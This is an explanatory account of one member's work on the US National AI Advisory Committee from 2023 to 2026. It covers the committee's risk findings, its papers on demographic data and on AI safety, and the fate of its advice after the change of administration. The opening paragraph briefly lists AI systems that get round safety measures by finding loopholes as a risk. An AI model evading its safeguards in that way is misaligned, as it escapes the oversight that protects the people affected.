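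The first finding covers deliberate misuse, unintended harm, and the circumvention of safety measures by people or by AI systems that find loopholes. The second covers economic and social risks, including inequality, lost privacy and misinformation. The third lists catastrophic risks: AI that acts unpredictably, the destabilisation of democracy, threats to national security, and manipulation and polarisation. The committee added that many of these were extreme versions of the risks it had already described.

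The fourth finding lists experts' suggestions for reducing the risks. Some would go well beyond a voluntary framework, such as licensing certain AI systems, making companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, requiring "kill switches" and taking products that break the rules off the market. The committee reported these ideas without recommending them. *NAIAC* (2025), NIST's archive list, places both October texts on risk among the non-decisional documents.

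The AI Futures group most likely drafted the findings, though the text names no individual authors. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* does not list O'Sullivan among the group's members, but its list dates from 2024, after another reorganisation. The committee included autonomous weapons, the issue over which O'Sullivan had left Clarifai, among the long-term risks. Russell had also campaigned against such weapons for years, so their inclusion is not evidence that O'Sullivan helped draft the findings.

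## The last working group, public remarks and the end of the term, 2024 to 2026

By February 2024 the committee had cut its nine working groups to five, and O'Sullivan no longer chaired one. O'Sullivan was a member of the group on Rights, Trust and Safety, which its own papers called Safety, Trust and Rights. NAIAC listed its chairs as Haven, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The other two members were Paula Goldman of Salesforce and Ashley Llorens of Microsoft.

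Of the four people who signed the 2023 statement, only Haven and O'Sullivan joined this group. Ballantyne now co-chaired the group on work, and Pasquale left the committee in February 2024. Half of the new group's six members worked for large technology companies, so a draft on rights had to satisfy industry members before it reached the full committee. That probably made drafts milder, but also easier for the committee to pass.

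### Which papers came from the group

The committee had nine drafts to debate on 2 May 2024, according to NAIAC's *Meeting Agenda* (2024). Two of the published papers, one on demographic data and one on AI safety, credit the working group and name all six members, including O'Sullivan, as contributors. This is better evidence of her involvement than a seat in a first-year group. Both papers record that a quorum of the committee approved them, which makes them formal advice.

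NAIAC's *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024) lists Ho, Fred Oswald and Trooper Sanders as its contributors, but not O'Sullivan.

A paper on data transparency probably began with O'Sullivan's group, which had organised a panel on the subject in February. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, proposed a minimum that developers should disclose about where their training data came from. Meghan Dierks of the health data company Komodo Health warned that openness about medical data could let someone re-identify patients. The May agenda lists a draft of findings and recommendations on "minimum standards" and, beneath it, a set of findings called "Towards Standards". NAIAC had evidently dropped the recommendations by the time it published *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024)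 as proceedings, which NIST files among the non-decisional documents.

### Measuring discrimination without the data

The 2023 recommendations had left open how to check for discrimination without knowing anyone's race, and the paper on demographic data took up that problem. In March 2024 the White House budget office had ordered agencies to test AI that affects people's rights for significant disparities between groups. A tool that strongly influences who gets Medicare, for example, would need such a test. But of the 25 agencies with published racial equity plans, 21 said they lacked the data, according to NAIAC's *Data Challenges and Privacy Protections for Safeguarding Civil Rights in Government* (2024).

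Two laws explain much of the shortage. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts agencies to the personal information they need for their work, and officials have not usually thought they needed to know people's race to run a benefits programme. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 requires a long review of new forms and surveys. Until 2022, officials in some Agriculture Department programmes made up for the missing data by guessing people's race from their appearance.

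The group described four better methods, each with a drawback:

- **Surveys** ask a random sample of people, but many don't reply.
- **Questions on application forms** reach everyone, but may put eligible people off applying.
- **Linking records** to another agency's data avoids asking again, but needs technical systems and must comply with the Privacy Act.
- **Statistical imputation** infers race from other information. It is cheap, but can bias the result.

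The last drawback can be serious. The hypothetical hiring tool approved 60% of one group and 42% of another, a ratio of 0.70. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the agency guesses each applicant's group correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the tool's decisions. The approval rate will then be 56.4% for the people it assigns to the first group and 45.6% for those it assigns to the second. The measured ratio is 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

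The committee recommended that agencies use such methods anyway, after weighing the risks to privacy. It asked the budget office to consider approving this kind of data collection faster, for instance by clearing a series of similar surveys at once. It also asked the office to consider explaining when demographic data count as "necessary" under the Privacy Act. The safeguards included a firewall, under which the staff who decide on benefits can't see anyone's race and a separate office checks for disparities. The Treasury had done this when it studied tax audits.

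This was the most practical advice O'Sullivan helped to produce, because it told officials which legal procedures they could use. Its weakness is that firewalls depend on the government that runs them. The group warned in a footnote that data collected for one purpose can be "repurposed and misused" under different oversight. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data between them, and in April the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration officials information about some taxpayers. Both measures show how quickly a promise about the use of personal information can lapse, although neither was about data on race. An anonymous survey would have been safer than a permanent record, though less complete.

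### A broad definition of AI safety

For its other paper, the group held a hearing on 5 March 2024, which Haven opened, according to NAIAC (2024). Fifteen experts from universities, civil society, government and AI developers spoke. NIST had launched the U.S. AI Safety Institute the previous November to develop tests for AI systems, and people disagreed about what "safety" should include. Some wanted to focus on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, others on harm that simpler systems were already causing.

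NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) covers both discrimination and the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It distinguishes two ways a system can be unsafe. The system may make a technical error, as when a self-driving car fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians. Or it may work as designed and still do damage, as when a criminal uses a language model to write convincing phishing emails. Testing the model alone will miss many problems of the second kind, since they depend on who is using the model and where.

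The evidence for widening the tests was good. One survey of evaluations of generative AI found that 86% measured what a system could do, rather than how people used it or how it affected society. Another study estimated that about 2% of AI research worldwide was on safety. In early 2024, the group judged that evidence for catastrophic risks was "for now, largely speculative".

The committee then recommended that the institute address both near-term and long-term risks, both simple and advanced systems, and both technical failures and effects on society. It also recommended that the government fund more research, especially on sociotechnical testing, through NIST, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies.

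O'Sullivan had backed the same approach to research in the first-year report, and the attention to existing harms is consistent with the 2023 statement. The breadth was also a convenient compromise, because nobody in the group had to give up a concern. It was less helpful to the institute, which had about $10 million from Congress for that year and was too small to work on everything, because the committee gave it no order of priority.

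### What O'Sullivan said in public

O'Sullivan spoke at outside events during the term, including a Reuters NEXT panel in November 2023 and a keynote at the Charlotte Women in Data Science conference in April 2024. O'Sullivan spoke at these events in a personal capacity, as the committee's disclaimer rule required. The committee's minutes are better evidence of how O'Sullivan acted as a member.

The fullest example is the meeting of 22 February 2024, recorded in NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). The Law Enforcement Subcommittee brought a work plan and three draft recommendations on openness about federal police use of AI. O'Sullivan didn't belong to the subcommittee and shouldn't be credited with its drafts, but she took an active part in the discussion.

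One draft would have made it harder for agencies to leave sensitive police tools off their public lists of AI systems. O'Sullivan asked whether to add regular audits of those lists. Subcommittee members preferred to work with the committee on a later recommendation covering every federal agency, rather than single out the police.

Another draft would have required agencies to publish policies on their use of high-risk AI. O'Sullivan suggested three additions about how agencies collect, keep, analyse and release data, and the subcommittee agreed to include them. This is the clearest surviving case of O'Sullivan alone changing a committee document. O'Sullivan also asked whether agencies should have to tell criminal defendants when AI had helped build the case against them. Subcommittee members replied that the policies were meant to inform the public in general, and that the subcommittee might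 take up individual cases later. A defendant who doesn't know about a faulty face match can't challenge it, so this was arguably the more important question.

In their last recorded remarks that day, O'Sullivan responded to Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS, who had urged members to imagine a society that benefits from AI rather than one that is merely safe from it. O'Sullivan said the priority given to safety should depend on how risky a particular system is. They also praised the range of views on the committee and asked members to combine a "compelling vision of benefit" with attention to safety.

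This sounds closer to Vogel and Manyika's 2023 letter than to the statement O'Sullivan had signed against putting corporate concerns first. But the two positions are compatible, since someone can hold that no system may violate civil rights and still want officials to spend more effort on a benefits algorithm than on a spelling checker. The minutes are a summary, so O'Sullivan may have put the point differently.

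NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024) does not list O'Sullivan among the attendees of a public session that July. It lists only six members, so the omission is weak evidence about O'Sullivan's commitment.

### Selling risk tools while advising on risk

O'Sullivan's company sold AI risk tools and stood to gain from rules requiring tests or audits, though the question about auditing the government's lists was only loosely related to that business. The business overlapped more directly with the working group's plan, described by NAIAC, to study the "technology tools and infrastructure" needed for accountability, including software, audits and impact assessments. NIST's list of the committee's work, which runs to January 2025, contains no paper on the subject.

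Federal ethics rules allow advisory committee members to work on general policy that affects their employer only as one of a class of similar firms. This exemption covers interests that come from employment, but not shares in the employer. O'Sullivan founded Vera, according to NKU, and so very probably owned part of it. If so, O'Sullivan would have needed a waiver or had to stand aside on any proposal with a direct and predictable effect on the company's value. Advice as general as a call for more safety research might not have required either.

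In the February votes, Llorens recused himself from one recommendation and Ayanna Howard from another, while O'Sullivan approved all four documents with edits. NIST scheduled a presentation on conflicts at the start of the May meeting, before members debated the two papers from O'Sullivan's group. None of this suggests that O'Sullivan broke a rule, but their advice deserves somewhat more weight on matters where Vera had nothing to sell, such as defendants' rights.

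### What the Biden administration did with the advice

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In its year-two report, the committee listed nine pieces of its work beside similar White House actions, under the heading "Adoptions to Date". NIST (2024) likewise said on a slide that the order had "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations", but NIST staffed the committee, so this was not an independent assessment.

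The comparison shows agreement but seldom shows that the committee caused anything, and in one case it reverses the order of events. The committee recommended in December 2023 that the government implement an AI Safety Institute within NIST, and later said this had "now been implemented by the White House". NIST had launched the institute a month before the recommendation.

The strongest evidence that the committee influenced the order is the requirement that each agency appoint a chief AI officer. The committee had proposed such posts five months earlier, with much the same duties. That advice came from the whole committee, and nothing links it to O'Sullivan in particular. The order also launched a pilot of the national AI research resource, which O'Sullivan's first-year research group had supported, but it credited the separate task force that had designed the resource.

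The committee even counted the joint statement by O'Sullivan and three colleagues as a success, matching it to the order's promises on civil rights and workplace surveillance, although the statement had never been committee advice. The administration had been making similar promises since the Blueprint in 2022, so it didn't need the four members to suggest them. But the order also directed the budget office to base minimum practices for agencies on both the Blueprint and NIST's framework, which the four had wanted.

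The October 2023 recommendations on rights came too late to shape the order, which Biden signed eleven days after the committee's meeting that month. The budget office published draft rules for agencies two days after the order, and the draft already singled out AI that affects rights or safety. The committee might have influenced the final rules, issued in March 2024, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

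The final rules on unacceptable risks were closer to the position of O'Sullivan's 2023 working group than to that of the full committee, which had made it optional to stop using a system. The budget office told agencies to "cease use" of AI in decisions if they couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. The rules also covered systems that control access to health care, housing and other essential services. An agency therefore had to test a benefits tool even if its mistakes affected every racial group equally, a harm for which the October recommendations set no standard.

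### What survived the change of government

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The budget office replaced its rules on 3 April. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make their systems comply with the old rules, so the protections applied in full for about four months.

Under the replacement, agencies still have chief AI officers. Before using "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that significantly affect civil rights or access to public services, they must still test it and assess its likely effects. They must also monitor the results, provide human oversight and stop using any system that doesn't comply. But the budget office dropped the separate requirement to look for disparities between demographic groups, so an agency can now follow the general procedure without calculating the ratio that would reveal a discriminatory hiring tool.

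In April 2025, the budget office replaced the government's October 2024 memo on buying AI, along with its rules on using AI. AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government*, an entry in a database of AI policies, marks the 2024 memo as "now defunct".

The May 2024 papers lost much of their basis. The one on demographic data relied on four executive orders, and Trump revoked three of them. The remaining order, which he issued in December 2020, tells agencies to use AI in a way that respects civil rights. In June 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with an emphasis on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The committee had advised against such a narrow focus.

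In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Risk tolerance was not among the topics to be removed, so the argument O'Sullivan's group made in 2023 would still apply to a framework revised this way. The plan also supported the national AI research resource.

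The advice on organisation and research lasted better than the advice on discrimination, which was closest to O'Sullivan's own concerns. This was because both administrations wanted agencies to use AI competently but only one wanted them to measure unequal results, and it had little to do with how well the committee argued.

### The committee after April 2025

The committee had tried to interest the new administration. A draft report, NAIAC (2025), is dated two days after the inauguration and proposes solutions to ten policy issues. The committee's summary of its advice named innovation, the workforce, coordination between agencies, and safety and standards that would help people adopt AI. It left out civil rights. This was a sensible way to approach a president who had just revoked several orders on equity, but it played down O'Sullivan's main subject. The draft was the whole committee's,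 and O'Sullivan's part in it is unknown.

The terms of O'Sullivan and the other remaining original members ended in April 2025. The Secretary of Commerce could have reappointed them, since the department allows two consecutive terms. Only four members had terms that ran later, to September 2027. They were appointed in September 2024 and included Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer.

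An archived copy of the committee's web page from the end of the Biden administration lists 22 meetings, the last on 4 September 2024. It is unclear whether the committee has met since. Congress created the committee, so a president can't abolish it by executive order, but the Secretary of Commerce can have much the same effect by leaving its seats empty.

In late 2026 the White House is taking advice on AI from its own task force and from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October and asked the council to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technology, and the control of AI models and accountability for them.
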